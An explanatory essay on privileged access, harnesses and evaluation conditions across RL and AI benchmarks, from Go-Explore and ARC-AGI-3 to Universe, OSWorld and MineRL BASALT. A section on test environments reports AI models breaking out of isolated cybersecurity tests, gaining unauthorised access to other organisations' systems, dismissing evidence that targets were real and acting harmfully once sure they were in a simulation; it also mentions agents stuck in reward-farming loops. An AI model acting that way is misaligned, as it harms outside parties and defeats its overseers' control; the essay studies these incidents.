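A person playing an Atari game sees the screen and moves the joystick. A researcher running the same game on a computer can also read its memory, copy its exact state and change its rules. An algorithm that relies on any of these abilities has privileged access, meaning access to the simulator that the stated task does not give the player. Two agents can therefore get the same score on the same game while solving quite different problems.

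### Kinds of access

| Kind of access | Example | When the algorithm uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internal state | An Atari pipeline reads the life counter to end episodes early | Training |
| Planning in the emulator | A search program tries out moves in a copy of the game before it chooses one | Play |
| Saving and restoring states | Go-Explore jumps back to any position it has reached before | Training |
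| Changing the rules | Go-Explore turns off sticky actions while it explores | Training |

Access to the simulator during play limits what we can conclude from a score. A program that tests its moves in a perfect copy of the game won't work where no such copy exists, as with a robot in a real kitchen. Access during training is easier to defend, because the finished agent may need only the screen.

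Access to the emulator doesn't make every game easy, though. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that UCT, a powerful search algorithm, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge even when it plans inside the emulator, because the game has too many states to search. Their own algorithm, Go-Explore, uses the emulator differently and started a debate about what researchers should allow in training.

### How Go-Explore finds distant rewards

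In Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. Most learning algorithms explore by mixing random actions into everything the agent does, including its return to the most promising place it has found. If the return takes 100 decisions, the agent acts at random 5% of the time, and any random action is fatal, the agent gets back with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about once in 170 attempts. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem derailment.

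The original version of Go-Explore skips the walk. It shrinks each frame to 11 × 8 grey pixels in about eight shades, and treats all frames that look the same at this resolution as one "cell". For each cell it stores the score, the actions that led there and a copy of the emulator's state. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored cell, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
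2. Restore the emulator to the state saved for that cell.
3. Take random actions for 100 decisions, usually repeating the previous action.
4. Store any new cells, and update an old one if the new route to it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

In a deterministic game, replaying the stored actions would reach the same state, but restoring that state cuts the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

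This phase produces a fixed list of actions, like the Brute's, which sticky actions would disrupt. It uses no neural network. A second phase turns such lists into a policy by using PPO to train a network, starting from a point near the end of a successful route. Once the network matches the route's score from there, training moves the starting point back a little, and repeats this until the network can play from the beginning. During this training the game includes sticky actions and random waits, and the finished network sees only the screen. The second phase also needs saved states, because practice runs start partway through the game.

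Researchers can also give Go-Explore domain knowledge by defining its cells by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys collected. Ecoffet and colleagues used their understanding of the game to write small programs that extracted these features from the pixels rather than the console's memory. For a simulated robot arm, however, they took the positions of the gripper, doors and latches from the simulator's internal state.

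The table shows average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, all from tests with sticky actions.

| Version | How it returns to a cell | Domain knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Restores the saved state | No | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Restores the saved state | Yes | 666,474 |
| 2021 | Restores the saved state | No | 43,791 |
| 2021 | Restores the saved state | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| 2021 | Walks back, using a policy | Yes | 97,728 |

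The best earlier algorithm tested with sticky actions scored 11,618, and the human record is about 1.2 million. In the 2021 results, domain knowledge multiplied the score by 40, while restoring saved states instead of walking back to them multiplied it by 18. Both ratios exaggerate the difference in skill because every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so an agent that can finish three levels can often keep scoring until the time limit. The score of the version that walks back was also still rising when training stopped.

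### The dispute over training conditions

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguished problems where an agent must handle randomness only once it is in use from those where it must also handle randomness while learning. They put most robotics in the first group, because robots usually train in a simulator before they enter the real world. They saw no principled reason to care whether training began in a deterministic simulator if the finished robot is reliable. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem.

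Toromanoff and colleagues disagreed. Their SABER rules require the same conditions in training and testing because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. They give no further argument, and robotics seems to be a counterexample, since training in a simulator is realistic there.

The robot arm experiment supports the case for using simulators. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Another algorithm earned a bonus for exploring the same cells as Go-Explore but could not restore states. It also found no reward, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. After the second phase, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials. These trials also took place in simulation, so they don't show that the policies would work on a real arm.

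Ecoffet and colleagues describe the "busy-highway problem", a weakness of their Go-Explore method. Suppose an agent can cross a highway on foot or take a longer route over a bridge. In a deterministic simulator, it can find an exact sequence of steps that dodges every car. Go-Explore keeps this sequence because it is shorter, but the second phase then fails because no agent can reliably cross on foot once the traffic varies. An agent that explored with randomness switched on would have learned to take the bridge.

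Go-Explore's scores are good evidence that a network can play Montezuma's Revenge very well from the screen, and that a simulator helps produce such a network. They are weaker evidence that Go-Explore explores better than algorithms that had to start every episode from the beginning, which is a harder task. This objection applies less to the version of Go-Explore that plays its way back to earlier states instead of restoring them in the simulator. That version still scored eight times as much as the best earlier algorithm, although it used domain knowledge.

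### What a harness gives a language model

For language models, privileged access usually comes through the harness. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue with a harness that read information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text, so the model didn't have to work out those details from the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol later beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Reading the screen was therefore a larger part of the task for GPT-5.6 Sol.

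ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical successful person:

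level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The score is capped, and later levels count for more. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Some games offer an undo button, which is not privileged access because people have it too. At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

The foundation initially allowed no harness in its official tests, and showed why with one that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. The games are deterministic, so a memorised sequence works as it did in Atari. Sticky actions would disrupt the replay, but the foundation instead ranks models on 55 games it has not published.

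A harness can also contain strategy. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these other games but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games, but the 97.1% suggests that some of the strategy did.

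Tools are another kind of help. In June 2026, a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python won first place in a contest run by ARC Prize. In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own simulator of each game as it played. The harness blocked every move until the simulator correctly reproduced all the moves so far. The model could then search the simulator for a route to the goal it had inferred. UCT also plans in a simulator, but GPT-5.6 Sol had to build its own from what it observed, so it did not have privileged access. The harness also ruled out restoring states, skipping levels and searching the web.

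GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.3% on the public games with this simulator-writing harness and 61.1% with Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding tool. Skoutnev and colleagues also give 7.8% for the model playing directly and credit their harness with the remaining 85.5 points. But 7.8% matches the model's official score on the unpublished games. On the public games, OpenAI measured 13.3% with the official setup. The fairest measure of what the harness adds is the 32-point gain over Codex, because both runs used the same model and games. The score doesn't account for the amount of text the model processed with the harness, which averaged 224,000 tokens (pieces of text) per move.

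### One model, two setups

OpenAI's 13.3% also depended on memory. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its recent moves and brief notes but lost the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the older conversation. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

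ARC Prize now uses two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company built for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
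| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning barely mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, though there the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately reasons in the visible notes instead, which the harness keeps. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort, probably because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier work.

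The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts, as the human testers could, without revealing anything about the games or suggesting moves. In that respect it is the fairer comparison with people, and with it GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, though it also tests how well a model takes notes.

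OpenAI argues that a test without its settings measures something customers never use, because it trains its models with those settings and uses them in its products. The ARC Prize Foundation itself gives another reason to value harness research, noting that prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside addition and later became part of the models.

It is hard to decide which help counts as part of the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. By this test, OpenAI's memory settings are acceptable but the simulator-writing harness is not. The harness has no rules for particular games, but it was designed for grid games and treats changes such as a colour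 disappearing as possible signs of progress.

### What a report should disclose

Chollet accepts that companies will use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". For a language model, the settings include what the harness reads from the game, what it keeps between moves, which tools it offers and what advice people wrote into it. For a trained agent like Go-Explore's, a report should also state whether training restored saved states, switched off randomness or used features that people chose for that game.

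ARC Prize covers much of this in its testing policy. It promises to label the harness, declare any tools and publish replays. It also discloses that it runs each test only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

Readers also need to know which games a score covers, because a score on the public games is no substitute for one on the unpublished games. In March the foundation described the public games as easier than the unpublished ones, but in its current policy it describes the public games as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, which fits the earlier description.

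Reports of a score can leave out these details. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without mentioning the harness. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* also omits it. The table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. The first score comes from the original setup, which deleted the model's reasoning, while the second matches GPT-6 Astra's best result with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%, so a large part of the apparent jump between the two models comes from the change of harness.

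## OpenAI Universe: realism against control

Universe, a remote-desktop platform OpenAI released in December 2016, gave agents almost no privileged access. Researchers could in principle turn any program into an environment without seeing its source code or memory, but this realism gave them much less control than they had over an emulator.

### How Universe worked

Each program ran in a Docker container, which packaged it with everything it needed to run. One server in the container sent the screen's pixels to the agent and received its key presses and mouse movements. A second server sent the rewards. For a Flash game, a script opened a browser inside the container, loaded the game and clicked through the menus.

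The Arcade Learning Environment reads an Atari score from the console's memory, but Flash games store scores in too many different ways for this to work. OpenAI therefore read scores from the screen. Ordinary text-recognition software struggled with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and animations, so OpenAI trained a neural network for the task. OpenAI staff looked through more than 30,000 Flash games to choose the 1,000 in the first release.

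The agent's reaction time depended on where the program ran. It averaged about 150 milliseconds over the public internet, with 110 for the screen to arrive, 10 to choose an action and 30 for the action to take effect. It fell to 80 milliseconds over a local network and 40 on a single machine, compared with an average of around 250 for people.

OpenAI used Pong to check that an agent could learn precise movements under these conditions. After an hour of training, its agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. But the game ran at four times normal speed, so a human reaction took one second of game time, compared with 0.16 seconds for an agent on the same machine. The result shows that an agent could learn despite the lag, but it is a poor comparison of human and agent skill at Pong.

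### What the realism cost

An emulator waits for the agent's next action and otherwise runs as fast as the processor allows. A Universe program ran in real time, whether or not the agent had chosen an action, and OpenAI's documentation warns that an agent can't take "thinking breaks". Even a reset returned before the program was ready, so the first observations were empty.

Running in real time also limits how quickly an agent can gather experience. At 60 frames a second, one copy of a game needs almost 39 days to produce 200 million frames, a common budget in Atari research. Running twenty copies in parallel cuts this to about two days but requires enough computers to run them all.

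Lag changes the task. At 60 frames a second, a reaction time of 40 milliseconds is between two and three frames, and 150 milliseconds is nine. An agent that has learned to move its bat two frames early will miss the ball when the delay is nine. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the system carries out each action n steps after the agent chooses it. More computers can help an agent keep up with a fast stream of observations, but they don't make its actions arrive sooner.

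If the lag is a constant n steps, adding the last n actions to the state restores the Markov property, much as adding the last executed action does for sticky actions. In Universe the lag fluctuated, so the same agent could face a different task on each run. Sticky actions also delay the agent, but by a random amount whose known distribution other labs can reproduce.

Real-time environments are hardest for slow models. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) proposes running several copies of the model at once. If a model needs one second to choose an action and the game needs an action every tenth of a second, ten copies started a tenth of a second apart can keep up, although each action responds to a screen that is a second old. This works if the game is fairly predictable over that second, but it can't help an agent dodge something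 that appeared half a second ago. The method allowed much larger models to learn from real-time simulations of Pokémon and Tetris.

Reading the score from the screen introduced errors into the reward. Suppose the score is 180 and the network misreads it as 780 for one frame. If the reward is the change in score, the agent receives +600 and then −600. These cancel out in the total, but the learning algorithm still reinforces whatever the agent did just before the first and discourages whatever it did just before the second. If the episode ends between them, the extra 600 points stay in the total.

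### Why Universe failed

When OpenAI introduced Universe's replacement, Gym Retro, in April 2018, it said it had not got good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously, could only run in real time and were often unreliable at detecting the state of a game from the screen. Gym Retro avoided these problems by going back to emulators and having the people who added each game find where its score was stored in memory. They also saved a state for episodes to start from. Gym Retro gave up browsers and desktop programs, which had been the more ambitious part of Universe.

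Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe's web agents, gave a different explanation in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He now thinks the project came "way too early". An agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward on a web page, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which can already interpret much of what is on the screen.

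A rough calculation supports this. Universe's screens had 1,024 × 768 pixels, so a random click hits a button of 100 × 30 pixels about once in 262 attempts. If a task needs three such clicks in a row, a random agent succeeds about once in 18 million attempts, which takes 125 days on average at five clicks a second. A simulator that runs ten times faster would cut this to less than two weeks, but requiring a fourth click would make success 262 times rarer. Faster simulation therefore can't compensate for rare rewards once tasks need more than a few correct clicks. A model that gets each click right 80% of the time, by contrast, completes all four in 41% of attempts.

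OpenAI's own reports from the time also support Karpathy's account of the web tasks. In 2016 its agents learned Pong and several racing games despite the lag, and these games give frequent rewards. On some browser tasks, agents had trouble finding any reward through reinforcement learning but could learn by imitating people. In 2018, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* identified sparse rewards as a problem in tasks such as booking flights, where one mistake can ruin the sequence.

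Gym Retro fixed the three faults OpenAI had blamed, so it provides a further test. OpenAI found that existing algorithms did very well on games with frequent rewards but still struggled when rewards were rare or the game required planning more than a few seconds ahead. Better control didn't fix badly chosen rewards either. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents got stuck in loops that earned points quickly, much like the boat in CoastRunners.

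But agents that start from pretrained models still need controlled environments. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on live websites is still unstable because of timeouts and bot detection, even though its agents start from pretrained models. Most likely, sparse rewards stopped Universe's agents from learning most web tasks, while the lack of control made its games slower and less reliable than they needed to be. Neither OpenAI nor Karpathy describes an experiment that separates the two causes.

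### Browsers and desktops under control

Universe included Mini World of Bits, a set of 80 small browser tasks that range from clicking a button to answering a message in a simulated email client. The pages are artificial, so a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, also wanted tasks on real websites, which change all the time. They paid people online to write questions and demonstrate how to find the answers on these sites. They recorded the traffic between browser and website so that an agent could later use a reproducible offline approximation of the site. OpenAI also used recordings for its flight-booking task, partly to avoid booking real flights.

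The small browser tasks still ran in real time. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) reports that this complicated training but did little harm in practice, because most of the tasks don't depend on timing. Unlike the ball in Pong, a form doesn't change while the agent decides what to type. Some earlier agents also had privileged access that let them select elements directly in the page's code, even ones that weren't visible. The 2022 agents used only a mouse and keyboard.

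WebArena gives researchers even more control because they host whole websites themselves, including a shop, a forum and a content management system. They can reset the sites and check the results with a program, but WebArena covers only a handful of sites.

*OSWorld*, released in 2024, gives the agent a virtual machine, a whole computer simulated in software. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, and a script checks the result. People completed just over 72% of the tasks.

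The virtual machines are connected to the internet, so the designers again lose some control over the environment. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025 and found that about 10% of its tasks relied on live data from the web. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. The script that checks the answer looks for elements at exact positions in the TripAdvisor website's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible and lower an agent's score even if the agent hadn't changed.

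OSWorld's maintainers also revised most of the task instructions in July 2025 and have since changed about another 10%. Epoch AI considers this unusual for this type of benchmark and warns that corrections to the tasks can be mistaken for progress by the models. As with Ant and Humanoid in Gym, one name covers several different tasks.

A real operating system also lets agents avoid the skill that a benchmark appears to test. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% agents can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. Using a terminal or scripts is legitimate, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well an agent handles windows and menus.

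### Copies and live websites in 2026

Live websites have become harder to use for research. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in the live-site benchmark Online-Mind2Web, and that website changes had made 22% of the tasks in another, WebVoyager, outdated. It therefore introduces 153 copies of real websites.

Copying all of Amazon would be impractical, so each copy contains the pages and functions its tasks need, plus some plausible wrong choices. A coding agent builds the site, and people then compare it with the original and try every task. This checking matters because 13 of the 26 sites in a pilot had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions.

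The developers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model on the copies and compared it with one trained on 704 live websites. Both started from the same model. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
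| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |

The model trained on copies did best on all three tests. However, the other two models' scores come from an earlier paper, and the live sites used in the first two tests may have changed since, which is the problem the copies were meant to solve. WebArena's sites stay the same, so its comparison is more reliable. On its 226 tasks, the model trained on copies completed about six more than the starting model, and the model trained on live sites completed about 13 fewer.

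The two models also practised different tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks on the copies require logging in, and more than a third change something the site stores, such as a booking. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the choice of tasks. But this still favours copies, because an agent can't responsibly practise thousands of purchases on a live shop.

Copies can also inflate an agent's score. Four models scored between 4 and 19 points higher on *WebHarbor*'s copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live originals. The developers attribute this to fewer blocked and outdated pages, though the copies could also be easier because they are simpler. The four models ranked in the same order on both. Some features are hard to copy, so the developers replaced interactive maps and live price displays with approximations or still versions.

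Kar and colleagues combine two cheaper methods. The first, like World of Bits, replays recorded traffic. Browser requests often don't match the recording exactly, because they contain the time or a temporary login code. The researchers' software replays each session, finds which parts of the requests have changed and writes rules to ignore them. It keeps a recording only if an agent can complete the task offline. This filter left about 15,600 tasks, but it also removed tasks that were too hard for the recording agent.

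In the second method, a coding agent invents new websites. These sites can store a shopping basket or a changed profile, which is hard to reproduce from a recording. However, they may differ from real sites in important ways. Models trained on invented sites did better on most tests than models trained only on recordings.

Running everything locally cut the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15. Overall training became only 30–40% faster, presumably because most of the remaining time is spent running and updating the model. Universe's agents needed just 10 milliseconds to choose an action, so waiting for the environment took up a much larger share of their time.

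Several environments deliberately restore some of the web's disorder. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to generated sites. *TimeWarp* (2026) offers several versions of the same site to imitate redesigns. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) hosts its own 31 websites to avoid layout changes and bot detection, but in some tasks a new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. In others, the screen keeps moving between the agent's observation and its action.

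Researchers choose these disturbances and can repeat them for every agent, as with sticky actions. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have still risen quickly. In June 2026 the best agent completed 20.6% of its tasks, most of which take a person more than an hour. By August the best result on the leaderboard from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* was 44.3%.

### Tests connected to real systems by mistake

A copy protects the outside world only if it is isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found cases in which models had reached outside systems without needing to break out.

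Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four incidents. Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

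The instructions described a control that nobody had adequately verified. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic listed precautions that might have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring tests as they ran. It also noted that such tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not in itself clear evidence that a model has left the simulation.

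That first account treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdraws part of this defence. It found that the models tended to dismiss or misread considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It also regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The revised view is more convincing because it draws on experiments that tested how a model's behaviour changed with the evidence it was shown. For the model in the most serious case, stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous.

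Live internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also carries risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when such access is worth the risk.

Anthropic also recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation. The model from the most serious incident was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting from this result how they would behave on real systems.

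## MineRL BASALT: Minecraft tasks judged by people

MineRL BASALT, a competition set in the building game Minecraft, uses human judges to assess results, unlike the browser and desktop tasks in the previous section, which use programs. Its organisers ran it in 2021 and 2022 to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons, rather than from a programmed reward.

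### Why a hidden reward is a poor test

Researchers had usually tested such methods on Atari games or MuJoCo robots, hiding the programmed reward from the agent during training and using it only to score the result. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) object that these environments can reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly soon dies or gets stuck, so even agents that only seek novelty and never receive a reward tend to score well.

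Their other example is Hopper, the one-legged MuJoCo robot. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied a family of methods that train a second network, the discriminator, to tell an agent's actions from an expert's. If D is the probability that an action came from the expert, a common choice is

reward = −log(1 − D)

The researchers left the discriminator untrained, so D was always 0.5 and every step earned a reward of about 0.69. This reward contains no information about hopping, but a fall ends the episode, so an agent earns more by staying up. Falling after 100 steps gives a total of 69, while staying up for all 1,000 steps gives 693. The trained agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper's real reward, roughly a third of the expert's score, without using demonstrations. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions,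 although the researchers had made copying harder by keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration.

In the *Alignment Newsletter*, the competition's lead organiser, Rohin Shah, describes this Hopper as standing still. Kostrikov and colleagues don't report how it moved, but its score is consistent with standing still, because a motionless Hopper gets about 1,000 from the upright bonus alone.

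The same reward does harm when the agent should finish quickly. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert walks from A to B and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from B to A once before finishing. A perfect discriminator gives 0.69 for each step from A to B, 1.10 for the step to the goal and nothing for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the agent is rewarded for circling. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that finishing can be worth more than carrying on.

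Researchers can also use the hidden reward themselves by tuning hyperparameters on it, which Shah argues may lead them to overestimate these methods. For example, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluates each combination of settings ten times during training and judges it by its best average reward. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since each gets the same help, but it can overstate how well they would work without a reward.

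If an agent's score swings between 500 and 1,500 during training, a researcher who can see the reward keeps the version that scored 1,500, but one who can't may end up with a version that scores 1,000. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls choosing without the reward "blind model selection". *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) compares methods under both conditions and finds that the results of two methods with discriminators varied greatly under blind selection.

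### Four tasks and a few sentences of instructions

BASALT's organisers wanted tasks that people could easily describe but not easily score with a program. These are the 2022 versions, with the average time that people took in the demonstrations:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Look for a cave and end the episode inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 min | 1 min |
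| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode with a scenic view of it | 5 min | 1.4 min |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 min | 2 min |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the village's style, without harming the village, then show it by turning around | 12 min | 6.5 min |

The agents saw only the screen. Participants could use any method, including hand-written rules, but they could not extract extra information from the simulator, even during training. This ruled out most of the privileged access that Go-Explore had used in Atari.

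The organisers also supplied recordings of people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 collection of nearly 14,000 videos and 361 hours of play. They count an attempt as successful if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time, which gives a success rate of 95%. Even this simple check is sometimes wrong. It accepts a cave search that ended within two seconds, probably through a misclick, and rejects 67 attempts in which the player found a cave but kept exploring.

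### From comparisons to ratings

Judges watched two videos of the same task, recorded from the same starting point, and chose the better agent or declared a draw. The organisers turned these verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft uses to match players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that each player has a skill s, but that performance varies around it from game to game with a standard deviation of β. Ignoring draws, the probability that A beats B is

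P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 × β))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Nobody knows the true skills, so the system keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each player. With its usual settings, β is 4.17, and a newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. If A wins the first match between two newcomers, A's estimate rises to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. The prediction for a rematch has to include those uncertainties:

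P(A wins) = Φ((29.2 − 20.8) / √(2 × 4.17² + 7.2² + 7.2²)) ≈ 0.76

If A wins again, each estimate moves by only 1.8 points, because the system expected this result. If B wins, each moves by 5.7.

For each task, the organisers then subtracted the average rating and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. This limit kept tiny differences from having a large effect on scores when all the agents behaved alike on a task. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. This score is relative to the other agents in the same competition, so scores from 2021 and 2022 are not comparable.

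### What won in 2021 and 2022

About 300 people registered for the 2021 competition, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline scored −0.21. The top three scores were so close that judging the agents again might have changed their order. All three teams' agents still succeeded far less often than people do.

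The winning team, KAIROS, used about 82,000 labelled images to train one network to recognise scenes, and trained another to move around by imitating people. The team wrote rules by hand for switching between subtasks and for carrying out subtasks that could not be learned from data. For instance, a script ended the cave task when the first network classified the scene as a cave with high confidence. KAIROS also won a prize for the most human-like behaviour.

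The runner-up, Obsidian, relied on imitation and used few rules. The third team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from preferences between short clips. To save time, it generated the preferences automatically by ranking human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. None of the top teams used human feedback during training, apart from the recorded demonstrations and labels.

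In 2022 the competition attracted 63 teams, up from 37. OpenAI provided VPT, a model trained on Minecraft videos that could already move around the world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores, which include two expert players and an agent that acted at random:

| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
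| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's average was closer to the baseline's than to either person's. The team used VPT to move and trained other networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled much of the rest, including building the house's pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the demonstrator did next.

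Both winners depended heavily on hand-written rules, though the retrospectives don't quantify their share. KAIROS's results in the two years also suggest how much rules helped. In 2022 the team switched to a method that learns from demonstrations and live human preferences. It won a research prize but came ninth, slightly below the baseline.

The organisers chose tasks whose rewards are hard to write, but scripting the tasks was not as hard. A program that builds one acceptable house is much easier to write than one that recognises every good house. Banning scripts would have required the organisers to decide where rules end and learning begins, so they allowed scripts and gave separate prizes for research.

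### How good were the judges?

The 2022 judging cost $14,849 and produced 3,049 usable comparisons, or nearly $5 each. The 65 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. They also had to justify each verdict in writing, which helped the organisers find and remove 417 poor answers, about 12% of the total.

Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, but only 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, so it is unclear which change mattered more. A low draw rate doesn't show that two judges would choose the same winner.

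On the house task, judges took just over six minutes on average to compare two videos, answer nine questions and write a justification. A person needs about that long to build one house, so unless the agents ended their episodes early, many judges must have skipped parts of the videos or sped them up.

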